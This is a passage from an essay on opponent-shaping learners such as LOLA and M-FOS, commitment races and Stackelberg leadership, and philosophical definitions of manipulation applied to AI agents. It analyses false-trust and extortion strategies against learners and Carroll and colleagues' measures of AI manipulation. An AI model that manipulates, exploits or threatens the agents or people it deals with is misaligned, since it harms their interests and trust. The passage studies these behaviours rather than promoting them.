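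The move that helps the leader also helps the follower in one market but hurts it in the other. When the leader raises its price, customers go to the follower, but when it raises its output, the price the follower can get falls. In an earlier version of the duopoly paper, von Stengel (2003) suggested that this makes the order of moves hard to settle. If following is more profitable than leading, both firms would rather wait, and if following is less profitable than moving at the same time, both want to go first.

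### Is committing first fair play?

There is a fairly strong case that committing first isn't manipulation. The leader will do what it has committed to, and the follower can see the commitment, so the follower isn't acting on a false picture. The follower also remains free to choose whatever reply suits it best. If manipulation requires deceiving someone or interfering with their choice, then the leader doesn't seem to be manipulating the follower.

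In the stag hunt and in Chicken, the follower can rely on the leader's commitment because the outcome is an equilibrium, so the leader has no reason to do anything else once the follower has responded. But when every passenger pays, each check costs the tram company 1 and brings in nothing extra, so the company would gain by quietly stopping. Its past checks would then mislead the passengers. In a game like this, something has to bind the leader to its commitment, such as a law, a contract or a program it cannot alter.

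A leader bound to one strategy is more honest than a LOLA agent in one respect, because a naive learner is right to believe that the leader's strategy is fixed. A LOLA agent exploits the learner's mistaken belief that its strategy is fixed too.

Making the commitment visible is harder. A driver in Chicken who sees the other throw the steering wheel out of the window knows that the other can't swerve, but a learner sees only moves. A long run of going straight could come from a player who can't swerve, or from one who is waiting for the learner to give way and would swerve if it didn't. The learner should swerve against the first player but might do better by holding out against the second, a possibility that a naive learner doesn't consider. Random commitments also take a long time to observe. In 20 trips, a passenger can expect about four checks at a rate of 20% and about two at a rate of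 10%, and could easily mistake one rate for the other.

The weakest of the three premises is that the follower is free to choose its best reply. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint also leaves the victim a best reply. The follower in Chicken chooses freely between −1 and −100, but those are its only options because the leader has already ruled out the two outcomes it would have preferred, 0 and +1. Commitment rules out outcomes in the stag hunt too, but there it removes the follower's risk of getting 0 by hunting stag alone, and the follower can still get 3 by hunting hare.

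A defender of the leader can reply that nobody owed the follower a payoff of 0 or +1, and that the follower could have committed first. This reply is somewhat persuasive when two drivers have equal chances to throw out the steering wheel. It is weaker when the follower is a naive learner, because its update rule doesn't take committing into account, though it may still answer a complaint from the owner who chose that rule.

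### Commitments that work as threats

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, made commitment central to the study of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up options, because the other side must then adapt to what remains. He also distinguished threats from simply moving first. Someone who makes a threat commits to a response they would rather not carry out, hoping the other side will comply and make it unnecessary.

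Going straight in Chicken is formally a first move, but it has much in common with a threat. If the follower refuses to swerve, both players lose 100, and the commitment works only because the follower believes the leader will go through with it. The stag hunt differs in what happens to a follower who refuses to give the reply the leader wants. There, the follower hunts hare and gets 3, the same as in the hare equilibrium, so only the leader is worse off. In Chicken, refusing takes the follower from about 0 to −100.

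In a repeated game, the leader can commit to a whole schedule of responses, such as tit-for-tat, which combines a promise with a threat. The definition of leadership also allows the leader to commit to terms that leave the follower barely better off for complying.

People's judgements of such commitments also depend on the setting. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, recounts a board game in which a friend said, roughly, that he was committing to make Kokotajlo lose if he made a certain move. Among their circle of players this was normal and fun, but Kokotajlo suspected that most people would call it unsportsmanlike or even bullying. (He made the move anyway.)

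### Races to commit

If the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins a game of chicken, both drivers have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo's essay describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about, as both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and they will give in themselves whenever they expect resisting to turn out worse. Whichever of two such agents commits first can therefore largely control the other.

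Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not strictly on clock time. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, so thinking longer and learning more can put it at a disadvantage. Each agent would therefore like to commit early, while it still knows little. If both do so in ignorance of each other, they can lock in an outcome that is terrible for both. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they are stuck in all-out war.

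He considers the objection that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program could do it by changing its own code, and that some AI systems may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He ends by saying he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

This race has already happened on a small scale in experiments. When Lu and colleagues had LOLA agents play Chicken, most of them went straight with high probability after a single update, because they predicted that the other player would learn to swerve. This worked well against a naive learner, with LOLA averaging 0.94 and the learner −0.97, whereas two naive learners averaged 0. But when two LOLA agents met, each tried to steer an opponent it wrongly modeled as naive, and they averaged −85.96. A crash gives each player −100 and the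 payoffs in every other outcome sum to zero, so they must have crashed about 86% of the time.

M-FOS normally began from a random strategy, which let LOLA commit first when the two played. M-FOS gave way and averaged −0.94, while LOLA averaged 0.87. The order of commitment decided who won, because the result flipped to 0.5 for M-FOS and −1.5 for LOLA when M-FOS could also choose its opening strategy. Those averages imply that M-FOS almost always went straight and LOLA almost always swerved, but that they still crashed about once in 200 rounds, which halved M-FOS's gain.

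Some pairs of shapers end up differently. M-FOS agents that had trained against each other averaged −0.01. They began training against naive learners and gradually shifted to copies of themselves, so each had faced opponents that might not yield.

A general remedy is harder to find. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent can escape the pressure to commit first by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might serve the narrower purpose of stopping two slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

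### Limits on what a leader can get

Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, a leader can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against a single no-regret learner whose payoffs it knows. Against some learners, it can get more than that by varying its play. The guarantee fails with several learners, because they also adapt to each other.

*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that a leader facing two no-regret learners can get less than its Stackelberg value. In its example, the learners each choose between two places, A and B, and each get 1 if they meet. The leader gets 1 if they meet at B and 0 if they meet at A. Its Stackelberg value is 1 if the learners break ties in its favour, but learners who start at A can stay there for ever without regret, in which case the leader gets 0.

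D'Andrea then changes the leader's payoffs so that the result can't be blamed on the optimistic treatment of ties. The leader now gets 0 whenever the learners meet, −1 when the first is at B and the second at A, and +1 when the first is at A and the second at B. Every Nash equilibrium between the learners gives the leader 0, so its Stackelberg value is 0 however they settle ties. But the learners can cycle through three rounds, with both at A, then both at B, then the first at B and the second at A. Each learner earns 1 in two rounds out of three, and neither could have done better by always going to the same place. The leader averages −1/3, which is less than its Stackelberg value.

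The leader in these examples has only one action, so it can't really steer anyone. The examples prove that the two-player guarantee doesn't carry over to larger groups, not that leaders usually do badly in them. D'Andrea also proves a weaker guarantee for learners that, for each action they use, don't regret having played it instead of some other action. By choosing its commitment well, a leader can secure the payoff it would get if such learners settled into the pattern of joint play that was worst for it. In the second example, that payoff is exactly −1/3.

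A leader that does not know the learner's payoffs may also be unable to secure its Stackelberg value. Zhang and colleagues construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the leader uses, some no-regret learner will hold it below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the games. This is possible because the no-regret standard allows a small share of bad moves, which the learner can use to mislead the leader about what the learner wants.

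This worst-case result concerns a learner that is especially ill-suited to the leader's method. DUOS could steer naive learners without seeing their payoffs, and Zhang and colleagues likewise show that a leader can succeed against narrower classes of learner. In one of their cases, the learner has only two actions and every update raises its payoff. In another, the leader knows the learner's update rule and step sizes. The leader first spends a small share of the rounds estimating the learner's payoffs from its responses. It then commits to a strategy that makes the reply it wants the best one by enough to allow for error, much as the tram company checks slightly more than 20% of trips.

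## What counts as manipulation

The defence of committing first was based on the assumption that manipulation means deceiving someone or interfering with their choice. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation means, and shaping counts as manipulation under some of their definitions but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018; March 2026 revision) separates the question of which kinds of influence are manipulation from that of when manipulation is wrong.

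Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, though doing so would answer both questions at once. Allen Wood argues that words like "manipulation" are more useful when they pick out facts that could give us a reason to condemn something. If "Alice manipulated Bob" only means that she influenced him wrongly, it can't explain why her influence was wrong.

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb seems justified. Marcia Baron defends a presumption against manipulation. Strong reasons can outweigh the presumption, and some settings cancel it altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives trickery in games and sports as an example. A shaper could therefore manipulate a learner in a competitive game without doing anything wrong. It is less clear that this excuse covers two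 companies' programs negotiating a contract.

Harm can't fully explain why manipulation is wrong. Someone who manipulates a friend into staying away from an abusive partner does the friend good, but it would still have been better to find another way. Others say manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy or treats a person as a device to operate. A simple learning program probably has no autonomy or dignity to violate, though its owner has interests that a shaper can damage. The definitions below concern only what manipulation is.

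### Persuasion, incentives and coercion

In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) call the task of distinguishing manipulation from similar kinds of influence the demarcation problem. A persuader gives someone reasons to weigh. An incentive, such as an employer's offer of overtime pay, makes one option more attractive. A coercer attaches such a heavy penalty to refusing that no one could reasonably expect the target to refuse. Jongepier and Klenk point out that persuasion and coercion both require the target to recognise a reason and act on it.

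Joseph Raz wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". By this test, shaping looks like an incentive, because Alice's moves change what each of Bob's strategies earns him but do not change his update rule.

But changing someone's situation can also look like manipulation. In an example by Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. The man deceived only the officer, yet he seems to have manipulated the psychiatrist too. A naive learner is in a similar position, because once Alice has arranged the payoffs, its learning rule determines what it does next. Unlike the psychiatrist, though, the learner doesn't know what is going on.

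### Four cases

Four cases will help compare the definitions. The last three use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two naive learners each end up with about −2 per round, while steady cooperation gives each player −1.

- Case A, an announced commitment: Alice tells Bob what she will play and cannot change it. Bob then replies. They could be playing the stag hunt or Chicken.
- Case B, open reciprocity: Alice plays tit-for-tat and says so. Every update that makes Bob cooperate more raises his payoff, and he ends at −1.
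- Case C, extortion: Alice cooperates five times in seven after Bob cooperates and never after he defects. Bob is a naive learner with no model of what she is doing. His updates lead him to cooperate every time, which gives him −1.57 and her −0.71. Compared with −2, she gains three times as much as he does.
- Case D, false trust: Alice plays tit-for-tat for 90 rounds while Bob cooperates, intending all along to defect in the last 10. She does so before his rule can adjust. He averages −1.2 over the 100 rounds and she averages −0.9.

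In cases A and B, assume that Bob can understand what Alice tells him, or that his owner can understand it and is free to change Bob's rule.

### Bypassing reason

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) rejects the view, which it describes as dominant, that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. The clearest examples of bypassing are hypnosis and what Eric Cave calls "crude behavioral conditioning". But very little would count as manipulation if it had to bypass reason completely. A politician who quotes scripture he doesn't believe would not count, because he relies on religious voters to reason from what he says.

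Gorin therefore tries several looser readings. One is that manipulators stir up states of mind that interfere with reasoning, like officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law. But this doesn't cover a doctor who steers a patient away from a treatment by saying that 10% of patients die instead of that 90% survive. The doctor creates no such state and only exploits a bias the patient already had. Another reading is that manipulators prevent people's reasoning from leading them to what they really have reason to do.

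Gorin's counterexample to this last reading is close to case D. Someone plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months. To make it believable, he spends the two months giving his target honest advice and sound arguments. He has to leave the country and never tells the lie. The advice was good and the target was right to follow it, but if the target later found the plan in the would-be liar's journal, he could reasonably feel manipulated.

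On the bypassing view, Alice's manipulation in case D starts only when she begins to defect, because until then Bob has good reason to cooperate. On Gorin's view, it starts with her first friendly move. Case A is not manipulation on the bypassing view, since Bob reasons from a true announcement. Case B isn't either if Bob's updates count as responses to reasons, and the verdict on case C also depends on whether they do.

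### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. On this account, an influence is covert if the target isn't aware of how it works and couldn't easily become aware. This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

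Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that manipulation is sometimes open. In an example from Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In an example from Gorin, an employee openly tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that the rival will lose a promotion. Jongepier and Klenk acknowledge that a defender of the hidden-influence view could call these cases coercion. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it, so whether someone is a manipulator would depend on how alert the target is.

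On the hidden-influence view, C and D are manipulation. A and B are not, but only because Bob understands what Alice tells him. If he were a naive learner with no attentive owner, he could not understand an announcement. Alice's tit-for-tat would then influence him in a way he couldn't discover, even though she concealed nothing. This would be manipulation under the hidden-influence view, unless the view were narrowed to influence that someone tries to hide.

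### Trickery

In his 1996 account, Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a broader form of deception. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous without cause. Other philosophers say the standards should be objective, and Barnhill adds that the influence must typically or probably be against the target's interests.

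Case D fits this account well, because Alice leads Bob to expect cooperation that she knows will stop. Case C fits badly, because Bob's rule already assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed before she does anything, and that assumption is correct if she never departs from her extortionate strategy. She would be tricking him only if she were ready to offer better terms and he had come to believe, falsely, that she wasn't.

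The best-known counterexamples to the trickery account are nagging and peer pressure, which needn't give anyone a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, adds the example of a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about winning. The voters are right to accept the arguments, yet the politician seems to manipulate them.

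In 2025, Noggle proposed a broader account in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. This might explain nagging, but it doesn't cover case C. Bob does better by giving in to Alice than by defecting, so he isn't acting against any better judgement his rule could supply.

### Pressure

In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion. They describe a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best treatment but takes it to avoid upsetting the doctor. Manipulation can't require pressure, since misdirection involves none, and most writers claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure.

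In case A, the amount of pressure depends on the game. The follower loses far more by refusing in Chicken than in the stag hunt, so Chicken is closer to coercion.

In both case B and case C, Bob gets −2 a round if he refuses to comply and always defects. If he complies, he gets −1 against the fair reciprocator in case B and −1.57 against the extortioner in case C. He therefore loses 1 a round by refusing in case B, but only 0.43 in case C. If this loss measures pressure, then, strangely, Alice puts more pressure on Bob when she treats him fairly.

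Rudinow's definition handles this better. He says manipulators either deceive their targets or play on a supposed weakness, and pressure counts as manipulation only when the manipulator expects that weakness to make the pressure irresistible. Tit-for-tat works just as well on a player who fully understands it, so it doesn't rely on any weakness. Extortion relies on Bob's inability to hold out for better terms, at least when Alice could be talked into them.

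### Indifference to reasons

Klenk offers an alternative to trickery that looks at what the manipulator fails to care about. His definition has two conditions:

1. The manipulator aims, through some method, to get the target to do, think or feel something.
2. The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first described manipulation as careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he dropped the word "careless" because it made manipulators sound lazy, and he now calls his account the indifference view. On this view, a manipulator may still offer good reasons, but only because they happen to work. This covers the guilt trip, the insincere politician, and Gorin's honest adviser.

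The definition is very broad. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children, but he doesn't condemn them for it because he treats manipulation as neither good nor bad in itself. A harder example is a shopkeeper who truthfully advertises a low price but would just as willingly have used a misleading label. He seems to meet both conditions, although his customers see the same sign and make the same choice as they would in an honest shop.

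A shaper that cares only about its own payoff is like this shopkeeper. It would manipulate Bob even in cases A and B, because it is open with him only when this increases its payoff. A shaper that chose to be open so that Bob could see his reasons would not manipulate him.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any strict definition of manipulation will work. He thinks an influence is manipulative to the extent that it resembles clear examples of manipulation, and he takes the central idea to be operating someone as a mechanism. LOLA's calculations fit that description almost literally. But Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, so on his view, calling LOLA manipulative is only a weak criticism.

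### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | A: announced commitment | B: open reciprocity | C: extortion | D: false trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | No | No, if updates respond to reasons | Disputed | Yes, once she defects |
| Hidden influence | No | No, if Bob understands | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | No | No | Not if Alice would never relent | Yes |
| Pressure alone | In Chicken, not the stag hunt | If C is | If B is | No |
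| Deception or playing on a weakness | No | No | Yes, if she relies on his not holding out | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | If she would have hidden it had that paid | If she would have hidden it had that paid | Yes | Yes |

The accounts broadly agree that case D is manipulation, except for the pressure account, which was never meant to cover trickery. But if the game unexpectedly ended after 90 rounds, Bob would have received −1 in every round and lost nothing, and Alice would have made exactly the same moves as in case B. The two cases would differ only in her plan. Gorin and Klenk would still call case D manipulation, and presumably so would Noggle, since he defines manipulation as an attempt.

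The setting also affects case D. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a form of manipulation in which someone argues only from true premises but deliberately leaves out facts the listener would find relevant. One condition is that the listener has no compelling reason to expect such omissions. This condition fails in an openly hostile quarrel, because nobody expects help from the other side. If two trading firms send out programs that they know to be rivals, Bob's owner can hardly claim to have expected loyalty from Alice. Bob's owner would have a stronger complaint if Alice's owner had presented her as a partner.

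The accounts disagree about Case C because they define manipulation by different faults. Alice may give Bob no false belief, so she can pass the trickery test while taking advantage of what he can't understand. Taking three times his gain might be unfair, and many people would call it exploitation, but an unequal bargain alone isn't manipulation under any of the accounts. If Bob fully understood Alice's terms and knew that she was bound to them, the same −1.57 would be a poor deal but not manipulation.

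### Does an update respond to reasons?

Most of these definitions were written with people in mind, and they assume that the target has reasons and can respond to them. But Bob has an update rule that moves him towards whatever earns him more reward. When Alice rewards him for cooperating, she could be giving him a reason to cooperate or bypassing his reasons.

There is a good case that Alice is giving Bob a reason. Bob aims for a higher payoff, so he has a reason to adopt a strategy that yields one. The slope he follows measures how his payoff changes with his strategy, and if cooperation stopped raising his payoff, his updates would move him away from it. Gorin describes rational capacities partly as the ability to evaluate options by one's own preferences and to act on the result. A naive learner like Bob does a simple version of this, and he has no higher faculty for Alice to bypass.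 Rewarding his updates seems to respect his reasons if offering a worker overtime pay respects the worker's.

The case for the opposite answer starts from conditioning, which also works through rewards. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it more often without any idea of why the food comes. Bob's rule similarly responds to the fact that cooperating currently brings more reward, but not to why it does, how long it will, or what Alice hopes to gain. For Klenk, an influence reveals reasons if it helps someone do what their reasons support because they recognise those reasons. Following a slope may be too crude to count as recognition. Claudia Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and LOLA's table of mixed derivatives in effect lists how far each lever moves the learner.

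These answers don't entirely conflict. Gorin points out, against Mills, that a good reason can also be an effective way to influence someone. The extra payoff can be a real reason for Bob to cooperate even if Alice cares only that it works. Whether she manipulates him seems to depend on whether her plan relies on facts that would count as reasons for Bob but that his rule cannot take into account.

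In case B, if Alice will keep playing tit-for-tat, steady cooperation is Bob's best reply, and a fully informed player who cared about future rounds would do the same. In case D, Bob's slope favours cooperating right up to the moment when it leaves him 2 a round worse off than if play had continued at −1. Alice's plan to defect should have stopped him, but it doesn't show in the payoffs until too late. This case fits Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation, which holds that manipulators turn a person's ability to act on reasons against itself instead of bypassing it. Alice's plan depends on Bob's rule working properly, which it does throughout.

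Whether Case C counts as manipulation depends on whether Alice would give way. Suppose she would switch to tit-for-tat if Bob refused for long enough. Refusing lowers his payoff by 0.43 a round compared with giving in, and tit-for-tat would then raise it by 0.57 a round, so he would recover the loss from ten rounds of refusal in less than eight rounds of tit-for-tat. Refusal also lowers Alice's payoff by about 1.29 a round, which gives her a motive to give way. A player who understood this might well hold out, but Bob can't take it into account under his rule, so Alice is bypassing a reason he has to refuse. If she is bound to her strategy, Bob can't win better terms by refusing, and he has no such reason for her to bypass.

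Whether the same play counts as manipulation can therefore depend on the learner. A sequence model that had seen late defections in training might predict one in case D and stop cooperating before the last ten rounds. To that learner, Alice's rewards would be closer to an ordinary offer.

### Measuring manipulation by AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and discusses how researchers could measure each. The paper focuses on manipulation of people, but most of the measurements also apply to a learner like Bob.

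An AI system has an incentive to change someone's behaviour if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram, with one node for the system's decision, one for its reward and others for the variables that connect them. If a path runs from the decision to the reward through the person's behaviour, the system can gain by changing that behaviour. When one agent shapes how another learns, such a path runs from the shaper's moves to the learner's next strategy and then to the shaper's later payoffs.

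This path exists in all four cases, so we can't distinguish them by incentives alone. It also exists when a naive learner plays against Bob. The learner's moves affect Bob just as Alice's do, but its updates ignore the effect. Carroll and colleagues describe doing this deliberately as a safeguard, by training a system on a model in which its outputs don't influence the user. They also warn that a longer planning horizon gives a system more opportunities to manipulate, which means M-FOS has many more than LOLA.

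Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware can be unreliable, because they can be wrong about how a system works and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest using people's understanding of the system as a rough substitute. With a program like Bob, an experimenter can check whether information about Alice's strategy changes his next update. Such information never changes the update of a naive learner that sees only payoffs.

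Measuring harm requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. One possible baseline is how people were at the start, but people change anyway, often for the better. Other researchers try to estimate how someone would have changed without the system.

How Bob fares depends on the baseline, which is hard to choose. If Alice had been a naive learner, he would have ended near −2, so he gains 1 in case B, 0.43 in case C and 0.8 in case D. If the alternative was steady cooperation at −1, he loses nothing in B, 0.57 in C and 0.2 in D. By either baseline, extortion (case C) leaves him worse off than false trust (case D), although false trust counts as manipulation on more of the accounts. A longer run of defections in case D could reverse the order. In case A, the follower gains in the stag hunt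 and loses in Chicken, compared with the equilibria without commitment used earlier.

### Whether a shaper intends to steer

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition leaves open whether the system is conscious or deserves blame. One test of intent they describe, by Hal Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

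LOLA appears to meet all four conditions by design. It could take an ordinary naive step instead, and in its original form it has access to the learner's parameters, so it can observe whether they change. Its shaping term meets the foresight and benefit conditions by calculating how LOLA's strategy will alter the learner's next update and how much that change benefits LOLA.

A stricter test, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, requires the action to be at least as good as every alternative by the system's own estimate. LOLA only takes a small step in a direction that it predicts will help, so it may fail this test on a technicality. Another test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. LOLA passes if it is updated to reflect that the learner has stopped learning, because the assumed step size falls to zero and the shaping term disappears.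 Without that update, it keeps trying to steer a learner that no longer learns. But people also act on mistaken beliefs, and we still say they intended what they attempted.

In this sense, LOLA intends to change the learner's next update, but not to mislead or harm the learner. In the game between the venue and the bar, its calculations were the same whether the bar ended up better or worse off. Noggle's 1996 account requires the manipulator to intend to make the target fall short of some standard, and LOLA has no standard for how a learner ought to update. Klenk's second condition requires less, and LOLA seems to meet it because its rule doesn't depend on whether the learner can see its reasons.

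It is much harder to say whether a shaper trained end to end intends anything. M-FOS has no built-in prediction of the learner, and it has learned by trial and error to play in ways that resemble Alice's play in cases C and D. The network may have learned to anticipate how learners respond, or it may only have picked up habits that happened to work on them. Ashton's foresight condition distinguishes these possibilities, but Carroll and colleagues note that the world models of model-free agents are often implicit and hard to access.

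Behaviour gives only partial evidence of whether a shaper foresees its effect on a learner. By replaying matches, Lee and colleagues showed that the way DUOS changed its play caused the learner's cooperation, but not that the DUOS network foresaw it. A more informative experiment would pair a shaper that has finished training with a learner that responds to rewards in an unfamiliar way. If the shaper quickly found a new way to steer the learner, it would appear to be planning, but not if it repeated its old routine. Retraining the shaper against the new learner wouldn't show whether it plans, because the training algorithm could find the new strategy without the network foreseeing anything.

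The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar puzzle about an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever gets people to do more of what its owner wants. Some philosophers say such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely like manipulation. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking for non-accidental influence, whether or not anyone intended it. A trained shaper's influence would be non-accidental, since training kept its strategy because of its effect on learners.

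The fault could also lie with the designer. Baron thinks that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Even if the shaper network plans nothing, its designer could be reckless in this way if they train it to maximise its own payoff, know that it will practise on thousands of naive learners, and never check what it does to them.

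## The technical definition: gaining more than a leader could

In the theory of learning in games, "manipulable" has an exact meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Hartline calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in at least one game, some opponent can get more than the leader's Stackelberg value, by an amount per round that doesn't shrink to zero as play goes on.

This definition describes the learner's algorithm, so a learner can be manipulable even if nobody takes advantage of it. It also suggests a test for the shaper's conduct. If a shaper keeps earning more than it could as a leader, it has exploited how the learner learns, and we can call that manipulation in the technical sense.

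### Selling to a buyer who learns

The idea came from research on auctions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer, whose value for the item varies at random. Something similar happens when a company is the only bidder for its own name as a search term and the search engine adjusts its minimum price based on past bids.

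In their worked example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. A seller who sticks to one price can average at most 1/4 a round. Suppose the seller instead lets the buyer bid either 0, which wins nothing, or 1, which wins the item. A winning bid costs nothing in the first half of the game and 1 in the second half. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value and bids 1 for as long as doing so has paid off overall:

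- When the item is worth 1, the buyer always bids 1 and never pays more than the item is worth.
- When it is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second. The early gains take until the last round to run out, so the buyer overpays for the whole second half.
- When it is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4 each time. It stops bidding a third of the way through the second half.

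The seller averages 1/3 a round. It can raise this to almost 1/2, the full average value of the items, by adding more possible bids and staggering their free and expensive periods. This leaves the buyer with almost no net gain.

The buyer's loss is harder to determine because it depends on which fixed price is the baseline. In the two-bid version, the buyer averages 1/8 a round. Fixed prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 are equally good for the seller, but they would leave the buyer with 1/4, 1/8 and 0 a round, respectively. Relative to these, the buyer loses 1/8, breaks even or gains 1/8.

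The seller's method works on any *mean-based* learner, one that almost never plays an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best. Exponential weights and many other standard no-regret rules are mean-based. Never bidding more than the item is worth protects a mean-based buyer only partly, since the seller in this example can still average 7/24 a round by lowering its minimum price over time.

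### The Up-Down game

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, showed that the problem isn't specific to auctions. Hartline's review uses a version of their example, in which the shaper chooses Up or Down and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. The shaper's payoff comes first, and e is a small positive number:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
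|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaper plays Up** | 0, e | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Shaper plays Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, which gives the shaper a payoff of 2. But a learner who expects Down will play Mid, and the shaper then loses 2.

Suppose the shaper commits to playing Up with probability p. The learner then expects (1 + e)p − 1 from Left, 1 − 2p from Mid and 0 from Right:

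| Probability of Up | Learner's best reply | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Mid | −2 | 1 − 2p |
| Between 1/2 and 1/(1 + e) | Right | 2 − 4p, at most 0 | 0 |
| Above 1/(1 + e) | Left | 0 | Between 0 and e |

The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. The shaper can get it by always playing Up, which gives the learner e, or by playing Up half the time, which gives the learner 0. (At exactly one half, Mid and Right tie, and the tie goes the shaper's way.)

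Now let the shaper play Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second. Take e = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, and assume for simplicity that the learner always plays the action with the best total so far. The table shows what each action would have earned in total by the end of each stage:

| Stage | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 rounds of Up | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
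| 50 rounds of Down | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left |
| 450 more rounds of Down | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right |

Mid is the best reply to Down, but its total payoff is so low after the first 500 rounds that it catches up only at the very end. The shaper gets 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game. As e shrinks, the average approaches 1. A real mean-based learner would shift more gradually, but in a long game this would lower the shaper's average very little.

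The learner gains 50 from Left, loses it when the shaper switches, and then earns nothing from Right, so it ends with 0. That is 0.1 a round less than it would have earned if the shaper had always played Up, but no less than if the shaper had committed to an even mixture. The learner also has no ordinary regret, since playing Mid or Right throughout would have earned 0 and playing Left throughout would have lost 450.

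The learner's *swap regret* is large, though. Swap regret is what a learner could have gained by picking a replacement for each action and playing the replacement every time. If the learner had played Mid in the 450 rounds where it played Right, it would have earned 1 each time. This comes to 0.45 a round, or about one half when e is very small.

But the learner could hardly have collected those 450 points. If it had moved to Mid, the shaper would have lost 2 points a round and would presumably have stopped playing Down. Swap regret does not account for this because, like ordinary regret, it holds the other player's moves fixed. The technical definition therefore measures how much more the shaper gains than it would by leading, which can be far more than the learner loses.

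Deng and colleagues also proved that nobody can beat the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner in a constant-sum game, where anything one player gains the other must lose. So a no-regret learner can be manipulated in the technical sense only in games where the shaper's gain doesn't have to come from the learner.

### Why learners without swap regret are safe

Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. Suppose the shaper played Up 60% of the time in the rounds where the learner played Right. If the learner has no swap regret, Right must have been a best reply to that 60–40 mixture, because otherwise another action would have done better in those rounds. The shaper could therefore have committed to the same mixture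 and received the same payoff from the same reply. Its average payoff in those rounds (−0.4 here) can't exceed the Stackelberg value, which is by definition the most it can get from any such commitment. The same argument applies to the rounds where the learner played Left or Mid, so the shaper's average over the whole game can't exceed the Stackelberg value either.

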